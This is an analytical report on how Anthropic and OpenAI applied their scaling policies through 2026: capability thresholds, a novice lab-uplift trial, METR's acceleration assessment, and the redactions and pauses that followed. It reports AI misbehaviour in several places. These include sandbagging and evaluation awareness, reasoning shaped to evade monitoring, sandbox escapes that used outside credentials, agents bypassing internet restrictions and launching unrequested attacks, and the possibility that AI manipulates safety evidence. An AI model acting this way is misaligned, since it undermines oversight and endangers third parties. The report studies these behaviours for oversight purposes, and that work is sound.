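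Finally, the developer has to leave a margin, because people will keep finding better ways to use a model after the tests end. Version 2.2 asked for informal forecasts of how much the results would rise with further training and elicitation before the next full round of tests. A new round was due when a model was notably more capable than the last one tested, or when six months of improvements in prompting, tools and fine-tuning had accumulated.

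Anthropic's Frontier Red Team wrote all this up in a capability report, and a separate internal team criticised it. As with the later Risk Reports, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the decision and had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

### Ruling a capability in and ruling it out

Testers can show that a model has an ability by getting it to succeed at a task that represents the ability well. Ruling the ability out is harder because a model may fail due to a poor prompt or a missing tool, so testers have to argue that no realistic attacker would get better results. A developer may therefore be unable to show either that a model is dangerous or that it isn't.

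Anthropic set numerical limits for this middle ground on its virology tasks. A score below 50% helped rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards, a score above 80% helped rule it in, and a score in between meant more evaluation was needed. The table lists some of the published cutoffs alongside the results. The models had five attempts on the virology tasks.

| Test | Bar | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
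|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-writing trial | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Virology task 1 | Out below 50%, in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | Out below 50%, in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions on biological weapons | As good as experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

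Someone who had only these cutoffs and scores could have reached a different decision about either model. Opus 4's uplift in the plan-writing trial was below the limit that Anthropic considered acceptable, but the company judged it too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both virology tasks, but Anthropic concluded that it did not need ASL-3. Deloitte's specialists had found it about as capable as its predecessor and clearly weaker than Opus 4.

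The plan-writing trial also could not have shown that a model had the ability. The control score was 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as much, and the upper bar was five times. The alternative bar was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a gain of 80 percentage points, no model could have met it either, because the largest possible gain was 75. When a company reports that a model stayed below a bar, readers should check whether the test allowed any model to reach it.

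### A trial in a real laboratory

Anthropic acknowledged that plans on paper are a weak substitute for real attempts, which also take materials, persistence and tacit knowledge (practical skill learned by doing). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026) tested whether AI helps with the physical work. They randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, into two groups. Seventy-six could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

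The participants worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. All had four hours of training in using language models, but nobody taught them the laboratory techniques or told them which materials to choose. Their five tasks together modelled the construction of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

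Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The interval is so wide because only nine people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the success rate they saw without AI, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

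The other results slightly favour the AI group. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. After the planned analysis, the researchers added a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They used it to estimate that the AI group's success on a typical task was about 1.4 times the internet group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

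The participants' accounts suggest why the gain was small. They said the models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading instructions.

The trial is good evidence against the strongest fears about the models of mid-2025. The models did not turn ordinary novices into competent virologists in eight weeks, since 73 of the 77 people who had access to them failed the central sequence. The trial also shows that high scores on written tests can exaggerate how much models help novices in the lab.

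The trial was so small that it could easily have missed a real effect, so it does not show that AI made no difference. It also measured the average novice, whereas the threshold concerns the rare person who is determined to succeed and may practise for much longer. Its result cannot be used to draw conclusions about later models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case.

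Other limits of the trial could make the risk look greater than it is. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they never joined the steps into one complete project. Someone who passed every task would still have been a long way from making a weapon.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic made its decision about Opus 4 a month before this trial began. It had started preparing earlier, after releasing the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, when it decided to give its next and most advanced model stronger protections whether or not tests had shown a need for them. Anthropic said it wanted the protections ready before they became necessary and expected to improve them through use.

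Opus 4 clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on several biology tests, and some outside testers reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed the threshold but could not rule it out, so in May 2025 it released Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action", its first release under those protections. Anthropic continued testing and said it might return to ASL-2 if the stronger measures turned out to be unnecessary.

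The word "precautionary" makes the step sound more voluntary than it was. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to act as though a model had passed a threshold whenever the company could not make the case that it hadn't. Anthropic's leaders decided whether the evidence was inconclusive, but once they found that it was, they had to apply ASL-3.

OpenAI faced a similar problem two months later, in July 2025. Its threshold for a High rating in biology was that a model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High and activated the matching safeguards, while stating that it had no "definitive evidence" that the system met the definition. It later used almost the same words about gpt-5-thinking, part of its GPT-5 release. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that ChatGPT agent was the first launch OpenAI had treated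 as High in biology and chemistry.

OpenAI argued mainly that small improvements add up. Earlier models had already been close to High, and the agent improved on them a little.

The tests gave mixed results. Seven experts who spent three to five hours each with a helpful-only version found that it could reduce days of research to minutes, especially for people with laboratory experience. They also found mistakes that could set a moderately experienced person back by months. They thought an inexperienced user would still need practical skill and judgement.

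Hong and colleagues' results would not have settled either decision. Their participants could use Opus 4 and o3 from the start, and GPT-5 for the last two weeks, but the interval was too wide for either company to have ruled out a substantial effect. The results also appeared in February 2026, the same month Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Physical trials are probably the best evidence available on novices, but when they take this long, their results apply to models the companies have already replaced.

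### How a test can mislead

A test with poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. When Anthropic reviewed its record in October 2024, it found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step (chain-of-thought prompting) or taking the best of several answers (best-of-N sampling). An attacker could have used either technique with almost no effort or money, so a test without them was a poor guide to what an attacker could get. Anthropic still thought the risk that it had badly underestimated a model was low, and it began tracking such gaps. The three-day delay described earlier happened because Anthropic's teams were improving elicitation. The company then lengthened its testing interval from three months to six so that staff would not have to rush.

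Other faults make a model look more capable than it is. If it finds the answers online or saw them in training, its score overstates what it can work out for itself. OpenAI lowered an earlier result for o3 on the laboratory protocol questions after removing more of this contamination. A model may also find a way to score well without doing the task. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that Anthropic warned about both problems in November 2026. It also warned about using AI models as judges. Such a judge may, for example, rate a harmful answer as safe because the answer includes a warning.

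A model saturates a test when it scores so high that the test no longer distinguishes it from a more capable one. By May 2025 Anthropic considered the image-based virology questions saturated, because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts. Such a score can't help rule an ability out, but it doesn't prove the model is dangerous either, because a model that can answer questions about viruses may not be able to help someone produce one.

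Saturation can also lead a company to discount a worrying result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports a test of whether the model could run influence campaigns. A helpful-only variant scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both points are fair, but the second would apply equally to a low score. A company should explain before a test what it will conclude from a high score, because if it would dismiss one, only a low score can affect its decision.

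Models may also recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. They might then behave better than they would in ordinary use, or deliberately perform badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which is known as sandbagging. Researchers can look for awareness by counting how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it seems to be in a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that the model mentioned tests less often than its predecessor. Further analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it, so the count was not a reliable measure of awareness.

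Thezvi agrees with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much, but expects later models to recognise tests more often and mention it less. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1, but reported that the model was among the best it had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Finding no suspicious remarks is therefore less reassuring than it was for earlier models.

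None of these sources reports a model deliberately failing a biology test. Anthropic itself says that poor elicitation has already happened, so for now it is the more pressing worry.

### From test scores to expert judgement

As models began to score near the maximum on the tests, companies relied more on the opinions of people who had worked with the models. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, objected that the decision on Opus 4.6 rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 people.

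Version 3.0 of the RSP, adopted the same month, moved further in this direction. According to *Section 2*, hugobowne's online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic now put less weight on whether a test ruled a capability in or out and more on its overall assessment of risk.

By 2026, little doubt remained about known biological weapons, and Anthropic judged that its most capable models could meaningfully help someone with basic training make one. It was less clear whether a model could replace the rare specialists needed to develop novel weapons, a threshold Anthropic calls CB-2. In June, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold, but described this as "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it concluded "with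 some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold either.

Sometimes the company compares a new model with one it has already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins its account of the risk evaluations by stating that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Relying on this comparison saves work and is sensible if the comparison is accurate. But if Anthropic underestimated the earlier model, the new assessment will repeat the error.

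Expert judgement can be as good as a test score. A virologist who has spent ten hours with a model may notice that its advice would fail in the lab, or that it combines several steps of a dangerous task unusually well. But outsiders can't repeat that judgement to check whether the experts should have been more worried, whereas they can easily check whether a score of 83% is above a threshold of 80%.

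### Precaution, and who decides

When the evidence is unclear, one reason to act as though a model has crossed the threshold is that leaving out necessary safeguards can do more harm than adding unnecessary ones. If a company adds safeguards it didn't need, some legitimate biologists get refusals and the company pays for extra computing, but it can reverse the decision. It may not find out that it left out necessary safeguards until after an attack.

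Waiting for proof also takes time, because test results take longer to interpret as models approach a threshold. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee who believed that releasing ChatGPT agent without its safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though the company couldn't be sure that the agent would help a novice. NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for rating the agent High and recommended this kind of precaution to other developers.

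This argument is convincing for the 2025 decisions, when both companies had safeguards ready and the cost of using them was moderate. It is harder to act on when the next level of protection would be very expensive or does not exist yet. A company then has a strong reason to conclude that it can rule out its model having reached the threshold.

The main objection to relying on judgement is that the developer is assessing its own model. Kumari reports that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models. Anthropic's staff choose the tests, decide how hard to push the model and interpret the results, and its chief executive helps make the final decision about a product that the company wants to sell. This matters even if everyone involved is honest, because people tend to interpret ambiguous evidence in the way that lets them carry on.

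Anthropic's record gives some support to both sides. With Opus 4 in 2025, it chose the stricter reading of a borderline result, though this was somewhat against its own interest. In September 2026 it disclosed that it was again uncertain, this time about CB-2, and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Those safeguards were already much stronger than the ones it had used before May 2025, so the second decision was not necessarily careless. But in 2025 a written rule required Anthropic to add protection when it was in doubt, and the public could see whether it did. In 2026 outsiders had no published score that would have required it to do more.

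## What followed when thresholds were reached in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, two companies said they had reached some of the most serious thresholds in their own scaling policies. OpenAI rated a new model, GPT-6 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September, and Anthropic told investors on 10 November it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Both companies also slowed part of their work that autumn. Anthropic's policy did not require this, and OpenAI's framework explains only some of what OpenAI did.

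### A threshold defined by speed

Version 3.4 of the RSP gives two ways to meet the automated-research threshold, and the November finding concerned the one based on the pace of progress. This test is met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling of that pace that AI has plausibly helped to cause and that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

In Anthropic's example, doubling the rate raises the yearly gain in the effective scale of training from 9-fold to 81-fold, because the acceleration acts as an exponent (9^2). At 1.5 times the normal rate the gain is 27-fold (9^1.5), and at 1.9 times it is about 65-fold.

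Anthropic wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same. It admits in the policy's list of changes that this has "proven difficult to operationalize", and nothing special happens at exactly double. It revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, so the wording it applied in November was four months old.

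### METR's estimate of the acceleration

The best outside evidence on Anthropic's pace comes from METR, whose staff examined the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the assessment at length, describes the access as unusually broad. METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, internal surveys, records of spending on AI agents, and forecasts for a future model. It also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

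METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also considered other evidence and judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

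The estimate depends heavily on models that the public had not seen. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR calls three of these Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. thezvi acknowledges that someone looking only at released models could argue that the rate had not changed, apart from a jump when the Mythos models arrived.

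The table applies several of the published figures to Anthropic's ninefold example. It is only an illustration, because an index of benchmark scores does not measure effective scale directly.

| Rate of progress | Where the figure comes from | Yearly gain in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A normal year | 9-fold |
| 1.3 | Low figure that would not have surprised METR | 17-fold |
| 1.7 | Anthropic's card for Haiku 5.5 | 42-fold |
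| 1.9 | METR's estimate from the index | 65-fold |
| 2 | Anthropic's threshold | 81-fold |
| 3 | High figure that would not have surprised METR | 729-fold |

The threshold also depends on what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. Infobae reports that METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but stressed that this number was very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mostly assisted them and made few fully autonomous contributions.

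Staff estimated their own gains to be much higher. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. They had reported half that gain a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and one person working faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. An engineer who writes code in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

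METR's central figures fall short of the threshold, and the 80% estimate widens the gap. If that estimate refers to the extra speed, AI accounts for 0.72 of the additional 0.9, so without AI Anthropic would now be progressing at 1.18 times its old rate. Its actual pace, 1.9 times the old rate, is about 1.6 times what it would be without AI. But if the true acceleration is 3, the same calculation gives 2.1, which is above the threshold. The available evidence therefore can't establish whether Anthropic had already doubled its pace.

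According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of the assessment, METR listed reasons why its estimate might be wrong in either direction. The index focuses on tasks whose results are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive. But some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index had sometimes understated improvements in real-world use.

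METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, thezvi writes, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. That makes it less likely that the evaluators' expectations biased their finding. METR also saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information.

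### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on material Anthropic had removed.

The cuts removed much of the analysis of bottlenecks and the forecasts for future models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended them in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

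The roadmap argument is reasonable, since other developers could use a detailed account of how to speed up AI research. But the redactions also protected Anthropic's commercial position while it was preparing to go public, and outsiders can't tell which reason justified a particular cut. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. thezvi endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators examine the evidence.

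Publishing everything might not have settled the question. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Even so, publication would have let other experts propose their own interpretations.

### METR's reviews of the Risk Reports

METR's assessment covered Anthropic's progress up to October. In a separate review, also published on 5 November, METR examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's August Risk Report.

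In the August report, Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI caused the 2025 speedup, but it thought its models had become important in sustaining the faster trend. METR, which had calculated 1.97 from the private version, concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", KSL reports.

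A factor of 1.97 is less than 2, so Anthropic's sentence was accurate. But "less than a factor of 2" also describes a factor of 1.2, and a reader would respond very differently to that. Anthropic could have written "close to 2", which would have given a fairer impression and still not disclosed the exact figure.

METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. By November, some were less inclined to give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described herself as a reader of the assessment, wrote that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed already. She was judging evidence up to October, so her view does not contradict her colleagues' view about July.

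METR had been more critical of Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. Anthropic had relied on a survey of people using its model, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration in AI research, which had become the central question by the time of the August report.

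### The finding of 10 November

Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its prospectus, the document that informs investors about a company before it sells shares. Zinner compares three versions of the relevant paragraph:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that it had failed to identify one in time in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
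- On 10 November, it stated that it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

Two days later Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A risk disclosure in a prospectus is an odd place for readers following the policy to learn that the company has met one of its four thresholds. On 5 November McCandlish had said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its progress, including its position under the RSP, within weeks.

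In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to being able to replace all the company's researchers. The card and the prospectus appear to conflict, but Zinner points out that both can be true, because the card is about one model and the prospectus is about the company's future progress.

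thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, rejects the system card's conclusion. He argues that Anthropic could not confidently deny that the model was accelerating research when METR had just estimated that AI had brought the company to nearly twice its previous pace. METR's estimate concerned a period that extended to Model 4, whereas Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3, but he considers the two reasonably close in capability. An early version of Model 3 that METR studied was also stronger at AI research than the released model.

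This is a good reason to doubt a confident denial, though Anthropic had called its assessment uncertain. It doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 alone crossed the threshold, because the company's pace depends on several models, its staff and their methods. A threshold for a whole company's pace is difficult to apply to a single model. If three models each contribute to a doubling, Anthropic could truthfully report for each one that it had not caused the doubling alone.

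Anthropic was right to allow for expectations. Benchmark scores appear only after a company has done the research and trained the model, so waiting for a measured doubling would mean acting late. But a finding based on a forecast is harder to check. Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had redacted the forecasts from METR's public report.

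### What the finding required under version 3.4

Meeting the threshold did not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop or delay anything. Both duties to delay in Appendix A depend on competitors, and neither clearly applied. A forecast about future models might be enough to show that a highly capable model is imminent. But one duty also requires a clear lead, the other requires strong evidence about every rival's safety measures, and Anthropic probably has neither.

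The policy's table lists what Anthropic plans to do at the threshold, without deadlines. The company had already worked on much of it through the Roadmap goals discussed earlier:

- Security research. Anthropic will fund and complete ambitious projects to protect its systems against the best-resourced attackers.
- Monitoring of its own AI development. It will keep central logs of all critical work and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying conduct by people or AI systems, and training that conflicts with Claude's Constitution.
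- Tests of its models' behaviour. These will include interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and adversarial tests of Anthropic's own auditing methods.
- Internal red-teaming. It should find possible jailbreaks better than the participants in Anthropic's bug bounties do together.
- Risk Reports. Anthropic will publish the status of all these measures and its important findings, subject to review by at least one outside party.

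By then Anthropic had stopped routinely checking training data against the Constitution, so an outsider would need to see its other reviews to know whether it is following the monitoring plan.

The next Risk Report is the most useful consequence. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, so after the August report the next is due by the end of February 2027. It must discuss which thresholds Anthropic believes it has crossed and, where relevant, whether it meets the corresponding standards in the industry-wide column. At this threshold those standards are very demanding. A developer should be able to argue convincingly that:

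- no user, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights;
- malicious insiders can't use their access to cause one either, including the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff;
- the models do not have dangerous goals from their training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

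Anthropic expects protecting against theft to require security roughly equal to SL4, the fourth of five levels on the RAND Corporation's scale for protecting model weights. It also warns that AI systems may by then be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, so developers should consider carefully whether the systems have manipulated the evidence.

Anthropic has not committed to following these standards unilaterally, so it could admit in the Risk Report that it doesn't meet them and continue building its AI. But the public would then know that the company considered its protections inadequate for that AI, and in what respects.

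The 30-day rule for internal models could require earlier publication. The 30 days would start if Anthropic determined that Model 4 poses significantly greater risks, but a finding about future models does not start the period.

### What version 2.2 would have required

Version 2.2 would have put Anthropic in a different position because the duties in that version did not depend on competitors. Its two thresholds for AI research, which came from a March 2025 revision, were the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic and the ability to dramatically accelerate the rate of effective scaling. If a model reached either, Anthropic would put new security protections in place before releasing it, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. Anthropic's list of changes for version 2.2 records only a narrower definition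 of insider threats, so these duties remained.

The old policy, version 2.2, would probably have required action much earlier. Under the precautionary rule that had decided how Anthropic handled Opus 4, if the company couldn't rule out that a model had reached a threshold, it had to add protections or hold the model back, even if every rival carried on. Anthropic was already struggling to rule out the automated-research threshold in February 2026. In November it was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 met that threshold and expected future models to do so.

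Version 2.2 defined the threshold in terms of effective scaling, while version 3.4 defines it by the overall capabilities of AI, so Anthropic could have met one definition without meeting the other. No one can know whether Anthropic would have kept the old rule once it became hard to follow. But under version 3.4, it could declare the threshold met and continue without changing its policy.

### What Anthropic did

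The Straits Times reported that in November, as precautions, Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses new frontier models to improve later ones and delayed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Neither step follows from the threshold finding under version 3.4. They fit better with the legislation Amodei was proposing, which includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He still considers a general stop or pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable.

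The waiting period is sensibly timed because it gives staff two weeks to find any hidden fault in a new model before the model helps to build its successor and perhaps passes the fault on. Two weeks is long enough for a round of tests, but METR's assessment of the company's acceleration took eleven weeks. The restriction applies to new models, so it does not necessarily stop researchers from using earlier ones.

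The six-week delay has a limited effect on the overall pace. Even if all progress at Anthropic stopped for six weeks, not just one training run, and continued at 1.9 times the old rate for the other 46 weeks, the company would average about 1.7 times its old rate over the year. The delay would have to be much longer to cancel the acceleration, although six weeks could be valuable if staff used them to finish a particular safeguard.

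Anthropic continued to release models. It made Claude Fable 5.2 broadly available and offered Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, mainly to organisations it had verified. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (a government body), METR and Frontier Design tested the model before release.

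One of Anthropic's own tests used more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine a model. Most of the tasks were impossible without escaping it. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The lower rate may therefore reflect better behaviour, greater caution under observation, or both.

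### OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets requirements according to what each model can do. For a Critical model, OpenAI must have safeguards during development as well as before release, and must halt development until it has specified adequate ones. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, this was a precaution.

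On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model was Critical. This was the company's first Critical rating for cybersecurity, about seven months after its first High one.

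OpenAI then released Astra despite its Critical rating, but with restrictions. It planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's full cyber capabilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. The release began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations, and OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that paying ChatGPT users and other customers would get access over the following days.

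The UK AI Security Institute later tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, against targets outside its assignment. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Astra's rate does not predict what customers will experience, because their version has the classifiers. But filtering harmful user requests would not be enough against a model that starts an attack on its own, so developers also have to monitor and restrict what the model does.

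### Pauses and a shelved release

In July, OpenAI's agents probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. After the attack, OpenAI announced in August a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. This training rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. By then it was planning to rewrite its safety rules.

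Another pause followed in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past an internet restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run. It then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

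Before the end of the month, OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The table separates what the framework appears to have required from what OpenAI chose to do. Some classifications are uncertain because the framework lets OpenAI judge which safeguards are adequate.

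| Step | Required by the framework? |
|---|---|
| Pausing internal Astra work without strengthened controls, August | Required for a Critical model; OpenAI acted before it had confirmed the rating |
| Limiting access to Astra's full cyber capabilities, September | Adequate safeguards were required; OpenAI chose this way of providing them |
| Pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks, August | Apparently chosen, as a response to an incident |
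| Pausing training and tool use for its most capable models, September | Apparently chosen; it covered a whole group of models after agents had exceeded their limits |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Unclear; required only if OpenAI judged the safeguards inadequate for the model's rating |

The widest pause followed incidents and was not directly linked to a new capability rating. OpenAI's thresholds measure only what a model is able to do. A model below all of them could still ignore instructions about which systems it may enter, and one that is very good at hacking might reliably stay within its assignment. OpenAI therefore also needed information about behaviour to decide what was safe to run.

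The framework therefore gives outsiders limited help in predicting when OpenAI will resume or release something. If OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Astra after a few more weeks of work, critics could ask whether its safeguards were adequate but could not cite a published limit on how often a model may exceed its authority.

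## Judging a policy whose author can rewrite it

A company that writes its own scaling policy can also change it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic needs nobody else's consent. OpenAI likewise writes and approves its own framework. Readers can judge how reliable a promise is by looking at what the company did with its earlier promises, especially once they became hard to keep.

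### How to compare two versions

It is best to begin with the old text, because a deleted sentence leaves no trace in the new one. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic offers redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of the RSP, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 were the largest revisions, so readers have to put the full documents side by side. Four questions are worth asking about each change:

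- What did the company remove or narrow? Definitions and footnotes can matter as much as the main promises.
- When did it make the change? If a release followed soon afterwards, the new wording may have decided which safeguards that release needed.
- What reason did it give, and does the reason cover everything it changed?
- Where did it announce the change, and how did it describe it? Anthropic uses the changelog at the back of the policy, its updates page, blog posts and, in August 2026, a section of its Risk Report. The descriptions don't always match.

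A reader can classify a change by looking for a case that the old and new texts would treat differently. The change is a loosening if the company could do less in that case under the new text, and a tightening if it would have to do more. If no such case exists, the company has only clarified what it meant. Raising a threshold counts as a loosening because safeguards become due later, even if the new threshold is more sensible.

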